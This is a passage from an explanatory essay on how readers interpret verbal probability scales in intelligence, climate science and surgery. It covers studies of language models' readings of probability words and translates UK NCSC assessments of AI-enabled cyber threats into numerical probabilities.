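The overlap score penalises readers for having a narrower range within the official band. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75 per cent is entirely inside the 55–80 band for that word, but she scores only 60 per cent because her range covers 15 of its 25 points. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, call this unduly punitive. An analyst who writes "likely" means that the probability is somewhere in the band, without implying that every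 value in it is possible. A reader with a narrower range has made no mistake, and people usually value precision.

Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the same answers by calculating what share of each reader's range lies inside the official band. The reader who said 60–75 per cent now scores 100 per cent. The one who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 per cent gave a range 14 points wide, 10 of them inside the band, so her score rises from 53 to about 71 per cent.

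Mandel and Irwin also treated faulty answers differently. Wintle and colleagues had reordered some people's answers when they were illogical, such as a minimum higher than the maximum. Mandel and Irwin saw no justification for this and left out 190 such cases. They also stopped counting some missing minimums as zero. The table compares the results.

| Measure | No guidance | Link to the scale | Tooltip | Band in brackets |
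|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as Wintle and colleagues scored it | 32% | 39% | 40% | 66% |
| Overlap, as Mandel and Irwin scored it | 51% | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| Best estimates inside the band (Wintle and colleagues) | 59% | 64% | 65% | 82% |

The new measure raised every overlap score but barely changed the order of the formats. A link to the scale adds 7 points on the original measure and 9 on the new one, while brackets add 34 and 31. Mandel and Irwin point out that the link is the closest of the four formats to what intelligence agencies do. This format does poorly even under the more generous scoring, so strict scoring is not a reason to dismiss the experiment.

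The new measure also has a weakness. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20–25 per cent gets full marks, although she has excluded most of what an analyst could mean by it, including a 40 per cent chance. Under the original formula she would score only 20 per cent. The new measure shows whether a reader stays inside the band, but the original is still needed to show whether she knows how wide the band is.

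### Words, ranges or both

Mandel and Irwin hesitate to recommend brackets, although their own analysis favours them. In "It is likely (55–80%) that the Blanks will attack", the range is the fixed definition of "likely", but a reader may take it to be the analyst's range for this particular attack. An analyst who thinks the probability is between 75 and 85 per cent, a range that falls across two bands, might choose "likely". A reader could then wrongly infer that she considers 55 per cent plausible.

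Analysts could instead drop the word and give only their own range. Mandel and Irwin compared the formats in another experiment with 1,202 people from Canada and the United States. The participants saw NATO's scale and then read an invented intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the version, the analyst thought it likely or unlikely that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants read the word alone, some read it with its range, as in "likely (namely, there is a 60%–90% chance)", and some read only the range.

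People who read the word alone gave a median answer of about 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the scale moments before. Those who saw a range could tell the high probability from the low one and agreed with the scale much better. Adding a word to the range made no difference to how well they understood the likelihood.

Half of the people who read the word alone had seen a scale with percentages, and the other half had seen one that only listed the words in order. The percentages raised overlap with the official bands from 33 to 40 per cent, but they did not bring readers' best estimates measurably closer. People could reopen the scale before answering, and those who did agreed with it better, but still not as well as people who had the range in front of them.

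Many of the answers at 50 per cent may not have been estimates. About 11 per cent of the people who read only a word gave 50 as their lowest, best and highest figure, compared with 0.3 per cent of those who saw a range. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people could not translate the word into a number, a difficulty unrelated to their skill with numbers. When the researchers left out everyone who answered about 50, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's bands.

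The invented assessment may have made the problem look worse than it is. It concerned the chance that *half* of the civilians would survive, and "half" was the only hint of a probability in the analyst's judgement for people who read no range, so some may have answered 50 per cent. Wintle and colleagues used real sentences without this feature, and their unguided readers put "likely" and "unlikely" on the correct sides of 50 per cent. In both experiments, a range in the sentence worked much better than a scale somewhere else.

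### Scales built from ordinary usage

Another remedy is to change the bands to match what people already think the words mean. The US bands are closer to everyday usage than the IPCC's. Most people take "very likely" to mean a probability in the 80s, which fits the US band of 80–95 per cent but not the IPCC's, which starts at 90. In Wintle's study, readers who saw no scale put 59 per cent of their best estimates inside the US bands. In the 2012 climate survey, people who had the IPCC's numbers in front of them put only 30 per cent of theirs inside the IPCC's bands. The comparison is rough because the participants and topics differed, but it suggests how much changing the bands could help.

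In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from how people use the phrases. For the intelligence scale, they asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, could replace each of eight phrases. The ratings gave a membership function for each analyst and phrase, a curve showing how well the phrase fits each probability. They averaged the curves for each phrase across analysts, then assigned each phrase the range where its average rating was higher than any other phrase's. For example, the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" is the probability at which their average curves cross.

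They tested the result on 27 British analysts, who rated the phrases similarly. On average, 79 per cent of the British readings fell inside the new bands, compared with 53 per cent for the US scale and 56 per cent for the scale that UK Defence Intelligence used at the time. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US scale than to the British one. A simpler method, which used only the one probability that best fitted each phrase, reached 58 per cent, so the gain depended on recording the full range of probabilities each phrase could convey.

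Ho and colleagues did the same for climate science. They built new bands from Americans' answers and tested them on people in Britain and Australia. About a quarter of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's bands, compared with 40 to 50 per cent inside the new ones. The table shows the version built from membership functions.

| Phrase | IPCC | Built from readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% |
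| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 75–100% |

A scientist who followed the new bands would call a 45 per cent chance "likely", but many readers would object that "likely" means more likely than not. The boundary is so low partly because the scale has only four phrases, with nothing like "an even chance" in the middle.

The ends of the scale are a bigger problem for anyone who writes about rare dangers. On average, the Canadian analysts thought "remote chance" best fitted a probability of 23 per cent, higher than the 19 per cent they gave for "very unlikely". The US band for "remote" is 1–5 per cent. The analysts disagreed widely about the phrase, so many may have meant something close to zero. But a scale that follows usage like this no longer has a phrase reserved for chances as small as 3 per cent. When Ho and colleagues left out the most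 extreme phrases, the US scale matched the British analysts' usage about as well as their new scale did. Most of the new scale's advantage therefore came from its wider end bands, and a wider band includes more answers whether or not it is informative.

It is also unclear how readers would respond to such a scale. The British analysts never saw the new bands, so the 79 per cent figure shows how well the scale fits their existing habits. Nobody in the study used the scale to write an assessment for someone else to interpret.

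Wintle and colleagues repeated part of this work with 809 members of the public and found that their interpretations were closer to the US scale than the Canadian analysts' were. Both groups gave the phrases at the ends of the scale less extreme meanings than the official ones. The analysts had no particular reason to follow an American scale, but the result suggests that people don't learn the official meanings just by working with estimates every day.

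### Surgeons and small risks

Surgeons have to describe risks much smaller than most of those in intelligence estimates, such as a 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 chance that an operation goes wrong. In 2022, Harris, Tran and colleagues tried to build a scale for ear, nose and throat surgery based on how people use probability words (*An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*). They planned four studies but gave up after the third.

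They first asked 49 surgeons training as specialists how they told patients about risk. Of these, 57 per cent mostly used words and 35 per cent mostly used numbers. The surgeons listed 84 different expressions, of which 56 came from only one surgeon each. The most common was "rare", which 33 surgeons used.

In the next study, 44 surgeons and 60 members of the public gave numbers for the ten most common expressions. The public gave higher numbers for all ten, from "extremely rare" to "likely", a tendency that would be called alarmist in the terms used for intelligence estimates. A patient who takes "rare" to mean a higher risk than the surgeon intended may refuse an operation that would have helped. The public's interpretations were also vaguer at the low end. The typical range for "unlikely" was 10 points wide for the public and 3 points for surgeons.

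In the third study, the researchers reversed the task to see which words patients would choose. They showed 100 people ten probabilities covering the range surgeons need: 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 60 per cent. Participants saw most of these as a percentage, as "1 in X" and as a picture, and wrote a word or phrase for each. Of the 94 who gave usable answers, only 14 used ten different expressions, while the typical participant used seven.

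The overlap was worst among the small risks. Eighteen people chose "unlikely" for a 10 per cent risk, 26 for 0.5 per cent and 17 for 0.1 per cent. The largest of these risks is a hundred times the smallest, but a patient who hears "unlikely" cannot know which the surgeon means. Even at 20 per cent, as many people wrote "likely" as "unlikely". The fourth study was meant to test the new scale on patients, but the researchers decided there was no scale to test.

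Harris and colleagues acknowledge that patients may not need ten levels. If hardly anyone would decide differently at 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 10,000, five levels might do. The European Union already has a five-level scale for the side effects of medicines:

| Expression | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | more than 1 in 10 |
| Common | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
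| Rare | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | no more than 1 in 10,000 |

Each limit is a tenth of the one above it, so the scale separates risks that the US and UK intelligence scales group together. But studies in English and German found that the public typically overestimates how often "rare" or "common" side effects occur. The British medicines regulator recommends using the words only with the numbers. The EU's words are also inconsistent with other scales. A side effect that affects 12 per cent of patients is "very common", while an IPCC author would call an event with a 12 per cent chance "unlikely".

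Participants in the third study had to choose their own words, so it shows only that ordinary English has no ready-made scale for small risks. People might still learn an artificial one, but the experiments with the IPCC, US and NATO scales are discouraging because so few readers look up a definition that is not in front of them. Harris and colleagues recommend numbers wherever people must distinguish between small risks that differ greatly in size. Their data come from surgery, but they expect the same to hold in other fields.

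They also review evidence that the order of words and numbers matters. In experiments by Sarah Jenkins and colleagues, readers still had problems with verbal expressions when a numerical range came after the word, but the problems were less severe when the number came first. Wintle put the numerical range in brackets after the word, so "a 5–20% chance (very unlikely)" might work even better than the format that performed best in her experiment.

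### Language models

People may now also ask an AI chatbot how worried to be about an official warning, or get an answer from it that contains "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, the systems behind such chatbots, to turn 11 expressions into numbers, ten times each. They compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had gathered in 1990 from studies of people.

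The models ranked the words in the same order as people, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models' numbers were higher. The difference was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at about 37. Numbers for "possible" also varied the most, both among models and among people.

The models' estimates for opposite words were also more symmetrical. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 per cent, while people's add up to only 85, a shortfall like the one Lichtenstein and Newman found. The gap between models and people seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but Petridis and colleagues regard this difference as only suggestive.

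These gaps could mislead people in either direction. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient will probably imagine a lower number than the model would have given and be too reassured. If a model interprets an analyst's "unlikely", it may report a higher probability than a human reader would. Both effects are small on average for the common words, and smaller than the differences between people.

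Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word meant. The answers from GPT-5.5, the most consistent model, differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Most of the other large models were within 8 points. Four of the smaller models did worse than a model that answered 50 every time, which would be off by an average of 25 points.

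Asking for an explanation usually made each model's answers more stable, but it also made the models differ more from each other. One small model put "almost certain" at 1 per cent because its explanation was about how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text. The study presented the expressions alone, whereas real readers meet them in sentences about a subject. According to Petridis and colleagues, a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and others found that models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models. A model that treats an agency's forecast as unlikely may therefore misreport how likely the agency thinks it is.

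Petridis and colleagues did not give the models an official scale, so their results describe the models' default behavior, not their ability to follow a definition. A model's instructions can include the scale every time, whereas most of Wintle's participants did not keep it in front of them.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several models answer questions and express their certainty in words. They first translated the words into numbers, using the average values people gave 115 expressions. If the translation works, right answers should tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. For GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 41 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

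Duan and colleagues then worked out which numbers would best predict whether each model's answers were correct. The table gives some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Expression | Human average | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

An answer could contain several expressions, and the method averages them, so the fitted values are not simple success rates. The value of 0 for "likely" probably comes from few examples. Even so, GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it wrote "confident" than when it wrote "almost certain", which people rank slightly higher. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may use the words differently. But a reader who applied the US band of 80–95 per cent to GPT-4o's "very likely" would have trusted those answers far too much,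 although that is the range an American analyst would have meant by the same words.

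## Words or numbers: the dispute over precision

Most agencies don't want analysts to state probabilities as numbers, even if readers understand an estimate best when the numbers are in the sentence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried percentages in 1976, but in a January 2015 memorandum it told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood (quoted in Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*).

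### Writers want words, readers want numbers

People generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words but to receive other people's in numbers. The psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called this the preference paradox in 1990. Dhami (2018) explains in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that words come more easily to people and let them show that the judgement itself is uncertain. Both preferences appear in intelligence work. Most readers who replied to the 1976 survey liked the percentages, while few analysts missed them afterwards. Kennedy resented his military advisers for not expressing their doubts about the Bay of Pigs more clearly.

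Alan Barnes, who ran a division of Canadian intelligence analysts, recorded why analysts there resisted numbers. According to Dhami, they found it hard to calculate a figure for something they could not fully know. They also feared that a figure would give readers a false sense of precision and that managers would use it to judge their performance.

### Keeping score

The analysts were right that others can use numbers to judge them, and this is one of the best arguments for numbers. If an analyst writes that a government "could" fall, no outcome can prove her wrong. She can also decide afterwards what she meant, which some scholars call "elastic redefinition".

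Barnes's own division used numbers to score its forecasts. Between 2005 and 2011 its analysts gave most of their forecasts about the Middle East and Africa one of nine fixed values on a scale from 0 to 10, where 1 stood for 10 per cent and 7.5 for 75 per cent. The numbers stayed in the internal drafts, and customers received only the words. Mandel explained in Policy Options that the numbers also helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean.

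Of the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes could score, 94 per cent were on the correct side of 50 per cent. But the forecasts were too cautious, most of all on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Moving nearly every forecast one step towards certainty, for example from 75 to 90 per cent, would have cut the average gap between forecasts and results from about 13 percentage points to 5. Managers could not have discovered or corrected this bias without the recorded numbers.

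Even in this division, about a third of the forecasts could not be scored. Of the 2,315 that did not depend on some other event happening first, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Another 381 had a number but described the event too loosely for anyone to say clearly whether it had happened.

An agency can also measure the accuracy of its forecasts without stating numbers, as long as each word has a fixed value. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with too little confidence. Where words have no fixed value, researchers have to guess what probabilities they imply. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, scored 99 American forecasts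 using probabilities that analysts inferred from the wording. They found the forecasts poorly calibrated on the whole, but some of the error may have come from the analysts' interpretations.

The official US and UK scales would allow the Canadian method. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

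### What rounding costs

A score is of little use if the numbers are arbitrary. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He thinks the analyst is back to relying on gut feeling. If he is right, rounding people's figures into a few broad categories should not make them less accurate.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether rounding forecasts into broader categories makes them less accurate. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers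 calculated the forecasts' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, then moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated the scores again.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 78 per cent chance. On the US scale this is "likely" (55–80 per cent), and the midpoint of that band is 67.5 per cent. If 78 of the events happen, her average penalty is:

Original: 0.78 × (1 − 0.78)² + 0.22 × 0.78² = 0.172

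Rounded: 0.78 × (1 − 0.675)² + 0.22 × 0.675² = 0.183

Rounding makes her score about 6 per cent worse. But if she is overconfident and only 60 of the events happen, rounding improves her score from 0.272 to 0.246. People are often overconfident, so rounding might well have improved the volunteers' scores too.

The forecasts mostly got worse when they were rounded. The table shows how much rounding raised the Brier score on the median question. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2 per cent in a tournament year.

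| Forecasters | US scale (seven bands) | Confidence levels (three categories) | "We judge" and similar verbs (two categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The two right-hand columns are strong evidence against using "we judge" or "high confidence" to convey likelihood. The case against the official scale is much weaker. Friedman and colleagues emphasise that every group consistently lost accuracy on it, but the typical loss was about 1 per cent. Superforecasters lost more, 6 per cent on average, because their errors were initially so small that a slight increase makes a large percentage.

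The results do not support the idea that only mathematical people can use precise numbers. Once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill, neither education nor numeracy scores predicted whose forecasts lost accuracy when rounded. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both did, so Kent's poets could probably learn to make useful distinctions between percentages.

All the volunteers wrote numbers, which the researchers then rounded. The study therefore measures the information lost by rounding to a coarse scale, but it cannot show whether the same people would have judged better or worse if they had thought in words from the start.

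### Is seven too many?

Some practitioners want fewer levels. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* is an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments. The analyst says only a tiny percentage of them used the official seven-step framework. The analyst calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome", recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely", and proposes four levels.

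Four levels would probably lose information. In the tournament, rounding forecasts to fewer than about six equal categories measurably reduced accuracy on the average question. Analysts also seem comfortable with that many. Dhami describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts listed their own probability phrases and used them to describe the chances on a spinner. They could list three to twelve phrases and listed eight on average. Each analyst used their phrases fairly consistently, but together they produced 170 different ones, so they would still have needed a common list.

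Even so, a scale that analysts ignore is useless, however well it performs in a tournament. The former analyst's replacement is also flawed because one of its four levels is "possible", defined as 30–50 per cent, and few probability words vary so much in meaning from reader to reader. An analyst who cannot choose between "likely" and "very likely" can also avoid that debate by writing "about 80 per cent".

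### Combining two judgements

Decisions often depend on several estimates at once. One scenario that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave to officials concerned American hostages in Syria. Analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a particular compound, and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Both phrases sound encouraging. In the numerical version of the scenario, the chances were 65 and 80 per cent:

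0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

The rescue is barely more likely to succeed than to fail. An official who had only the words and the US bands could work out that the chance was between 44 per cent (0.55 × 0.80) and 76 per cent (0.80 × 0.95), but few people would do that in a meeting. Mandel, Dhami and others have found in experiments that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately when given words instead of single numbers.

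### Do numbers make readers reckless?

The UK government reasonably worries that a figure such as 55 per cent looks too exact. A minister can't tell from the figure alone whether it came from a statistical model or from an analyst's instinct. If he assumes it came from a model, he may take a risk he would otherwise have avoided, or decide he doesn't need more intelligence.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested both possibilities. They gave three scenarios (the hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces) to 208 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers, and to 1,458 members of the public. Another 199 officials, on a different military course, received only the hostage scenario. In each group, some people read probability words and the rest read percentages. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and their support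 for waiting for more information.

The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is mixed, but there is no sign that they cause the recklessness the UK government fears. In the second group of officials, those who read numbers supported the rescue less than those who read words (an average of 4.5 against 5.3) and supported waiting more (4.1 against 3.1). Numbers also made members of the public more cautious. At the War College, support for action across the three scenarios was only 0.1 points lower among those who read numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.

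The extra caution may also have come from the particular numbers used. The verbal version of the hostage scenario described harm to civilians from the raid as "unlikely", while the numerical version put the chance at 35 per cent. In other studies, people have usually taken "unlikely" to mean about 20 per cent. The officials who read numbers may therefore have opposed the raid because they thought it more dangerous, rather than because numbers make people think harder. If so, the verbal version led the other officials to underestimate the risk.

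Both versions of the hostage scenario also included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information. The experiment therefore supports giving officials a number with a warning. A newspaper that prints "55 per cent" in a headline will probably drop the warning, and readers might then respond differently.

### Do numbers make analysts overconfident?

Numbers may do more harm to the people who write them than to the people who read them. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the War College officials and 1,561 members of the public how likely various statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases. They gave more extreme answers, and these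 were often wrong.

The size of the gap depends on the values assigned to the phrases, and it shrank to 8 per cent when the researchers used those in the current US scale. The weakest forecasters accounted for much of the gap, and the better half of the officials showed no reliable difference. The gap may arise because people who answer in percentages start from 100 and come down a little, to 95 or 90, whereas people choosing from a list of phrases can pick "very likely", which covers chances as low as 80 per cent. The three researchers still favour numbers on balance, but they warn that precision has drawbacks.

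Friedman's larger survey of officials, published in 2025, found similar overconfidence whether participants answered with numbers or with words from the US scale. The choice of format therefore looks less important, and words may hide overconfidence more than they prevent it.

The survey also found a bias towards believing false statements. When officials answered "90 per cent", the statements were true only 57 per cent of the time. When they answered "10 per cent", the statements were true 32 per cent of the time, an underestimate that matters for warnings.

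A little training helped. Participants who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. Both scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. The Canadian analysts did far better with the same kind of numbers, perhaps because they had weeks to work on a forecast, colleagues to consult and a manager to convince.

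### Would a range be more honest?

A numerical range seems a natural compromise. The UK objects to figures such as 55 per cent, but its objection is much weaker against "55–75 per cent", which the Yardstick already gives as the approximate meaning of "likely". Analysts could also give their own ranges, as Mandel and Irwin suggest.

The width of a probability range matters for some decisions and not for others. For example, one rescue mission might have a 60–70 per cent chance of success and another a 40–90 per cent chance, so that both ranges centre on 65 per cent. A president who has to decide tonight should treat the missions alike if the outcomes are equally good or bad and nothing favours one end of either range. If he can wait two days for better photographs, waiting is worth more for the second mission, because the new evidence could change the estimate substantially. The width of the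 range then indicates confidence more exactly than a rating of "low" or "moderate" would.

A reader has to know what the width of a range means. A range of 40–90 per cent could show how far new evidence might move the estimate, or how much the analysts disagreed. A range printed beside "likely" may just be the official definition of the word. A sceptic can also ask why the lower endpoint is 40 and not 35. Giving a range is a good answer to the charge of false precision only if the analyst explains how she arrived at it. Writers can also use a wide range to avoid committing themselves, since "10–90 per cent" is almost as hard to prove wrong as "possible".

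For ordinary forecasts, such as whether a government will fall within six months, the evidence favours putting a number or a narrow range in the sentence. Readers understand numbers better than words, analysts can learn from the results, and the tests so far give little reason to think officials will trust numbers too much. For most forecasters, numbers are only slightly more accurate than a seven-band scale, so an agency that keeps its words but prints the numerical ranges beside them gets most of the benefit.

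### Chances too small to test

None of these studies shows that people can put a meaningful number on a very unlikely event. The tournament forecasts came, on average, 76 days before a question closed, and every question needed a clear outcome. The Canadian scale had no value between 0 and 10 per cent, so the analysts' good record on it does not show whether they could tell a 5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent one.

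When the researchers moved all the tournament forecasts below about 14 per cent to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' scores became 32 per cent worse on the median question, which suggests that they could distinguish between small chances. The result was mixed for forecasters as a whole, and their rounded forecasts did slightly better than the originals on the median question.

The scoring rule gives little weight to the differences in probability that matter most for disasters. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 3 per cent, she has exaggerated the danger thirtyfold, but her expected extra penalty is only (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008. That barely changes her record, since the average score in the tournament was 0.153.

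An agency's probabilities can be checked against outcomes when they cover many separate dangers. If it gives each of 100 dangers a 3 per cent chance, about three should happen, whereas at 0.1 per cent each, probably none will. An event without precedent cannot be checked this way. Any estimate of its probability depends entirely on the argument behind it, and a forecaster's good record on elections and ceasefires is only indirect evidence of an ability to judge such an event.

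A number can still be useful there. Two experts who both call a catastrophe "remote" may not notice that one means 1 in 30 and the other 1 in 10,000, and figures would at least reveal the disagreement. But false precision is also a more serious worry, because nobody can correct the figure by experience. The officials in the hostage experiment read chances such as 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent. They might treat "1 in 1,000" differently, since it looks like a measured rate.

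## AI threat assessments that use an intelligence scale, 2024 to 2026

Analysts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, have applied the Probability Yardstick to AI in published assessments since January 2024. They draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) covered the next two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) updated it. Both print the Yardstick just above the key judgements. According to both, the analysts use it "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction", so a reader should be able to convert any of their forecasts into numbers.

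### The judgements in numbers

The table translates some of the main judgements, shortened here, using the Yardstick's approximate bands.

| Date | Judgement | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years | almost certainly | 95% to below 100% |
| 2024 | AI will make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers exploit them | highly likely | 80–90% |
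| 2024 | Criminals' use of AI will contribute to the global ransomware threat | likely | 55–75% |
| 2024 | Highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model to evade detection | realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | unlikely | 25–35% |
| 2025 | AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | almost certainly | 95% to below 100% |
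| 2025 | AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to intrude | highly likely | 80–90% |
| 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely | 25–35% |
| 2025 | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |

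Most of the forecasts use terms from the top of the scale. The next table shows how many times each term appears, excluding the Yardstick itself and its heading.

| Term | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 9 | 19 |
| Highly likely | 6 | 10 |
| Likely | 4 | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | 3 | 2 |
| Unlikely | 1 | 1 |
| Highly unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| Remote chance | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 38 |

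The 2025 total includes repeats because the section headings restate the key judgements. Without the repeats, "almost certain" still accounts for 14 of 31 uses.

The analysts mostly use "almost certainly" for broad trends: attacks will increase, attackers will exploit AI systems, and AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. These forecasts have a direction but no minimum size, so the 2025 judgement that AI will make attackers more efficient would be correct whether the gain was 1 per cent or tenfold. A few are hardly forecasts. For example, the NCSC's statement that organisations that use AI "will almost certainly need" to keep their security up to date is advice.

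The lower terms mostly belong to specific and more serious developments, such as fully automated attacks. An exception is the "remote chance" in 2025, which concerns something good. A detailed forecast should usually get a lower term than a vague one, because an event with more conditions to satisfy is less probable. The pattern therefore does not mean that the analysts exaggerated the trends or played down the worst cases. But a reader who remembers only "almost certain" may apply it to a disaster that the analysts thought less likely than not.

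The terms are not always consistent. A key judgement of May 2025 is that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI threats and those that don't, "making cyber security at scale increasingly important". In a later heading, this growing importance is only "likely", which is at least 20 percentage points lower on the Yardstick. The analysts may have meant "almost certainly" to apply only to the divide, but the sentence is ambiguous.

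### Critical systems, if defences lag

The 2025 judgement about critical systems begins with a condition, "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations", so the 40 to 50 per cent range applies only if defences fail to keep up. The NCSC does not give the probability of that failure or the probability of the outcome if defences do keep up, and a reader would need both to calculate the overall probability.

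Suppose the chance that critical systems become more vulnerable is 45 per cent if defences lag and 10 per cent if they keep up. If there is a 60 per cent chance of a lag, the overall probability is:

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31

If the chance of a lag is 90 per cent, it is:

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.415

On the Yardstick, 31 per cent is "unlikely" and 41.5 per cent is "a realistic possibility". The published sentence is compatible with both. It comes close to the "if X were to occur then Y might happen" form that the UK government advises against in its standards, but it at least replaces "might" with a term from the scale.

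The probability is also surprisingly low for the outcome as worded. If attackers improve and defenders change nothing, critical systems seem almost bound to become at least slightly more vulnerable. The same assessment calls it "highly likely" that faster exploitation of known flaws will contribute to an increased threat to critical national infrastructure. When they chose "realistic possibility", the analysts probably had in mind a larger change, such as a serious loss of security across many essential services. The assessment sets no threshold, so readers can take the outcome to mean anything from a small deterioration to a national emergency.

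### Assuming no breakthrough

The NCSC's entire 2024 assessment was conditional on "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over the two years it covered. The NCSC recommended keeping this assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect malware development. The assessment's glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society and gives artificial general intelligence as one example.

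Every percentage in that assessment therefore describes a world without a breakthrough. The assessment does not estimate how likely such a world was. If there was a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and a breakthrough would have made advanced uses of AI 90 per cent likely, a 30 per cent forecast would have become:

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.36

That is just above the band for "unlikely". The correction is small in this example, but it grows quickly as the chance of a breakthrough rises. The readers who worried most about AI in 2024 thought that chance was high, so they could accept all the NCSC's reasoning and still consider its forecasts too low.

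The assumption is also hard to check. In late 2024, AI developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A critic could call these models a significant breakthrough and set the forecasts aside, while a defender could reply that the models had not yet transformed society.

In May 2025 the analysts replaced the assumption with a warning that AI was changing fast and that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the Yardstick means a 55–75 per cent chance. The two statements are compatible, because a technical surprise can be much smaller than a breakthrough in transformative AI. But the warning does not make clear whether the other forecasts already allow for a surprise. A confidence rating would have helped, and neither assessment gives one for any judgement.

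### "Uplift" and other words outside the scale

The 2024 assessment includes a table of how much AI would improve the abilities of different attackers. It uses a second scale, with four levels of "uplift":

minimal uplift → moderate uplift → uplift → significant uplift

Readers who skip the key are unlikely to guess that plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". The levels have no numbers, and "no uplift" appears in the table but not in the key. The table also mixes the probability and size scales. For the malware of highly capable states, it gives both a probability and a size, "Realistic possibility of uplift", but for less capable states it gives only a size, "Minimal uplift". The reader cannot tell whether the analysts were certain of the minimal uplift or left out the probability to save space.

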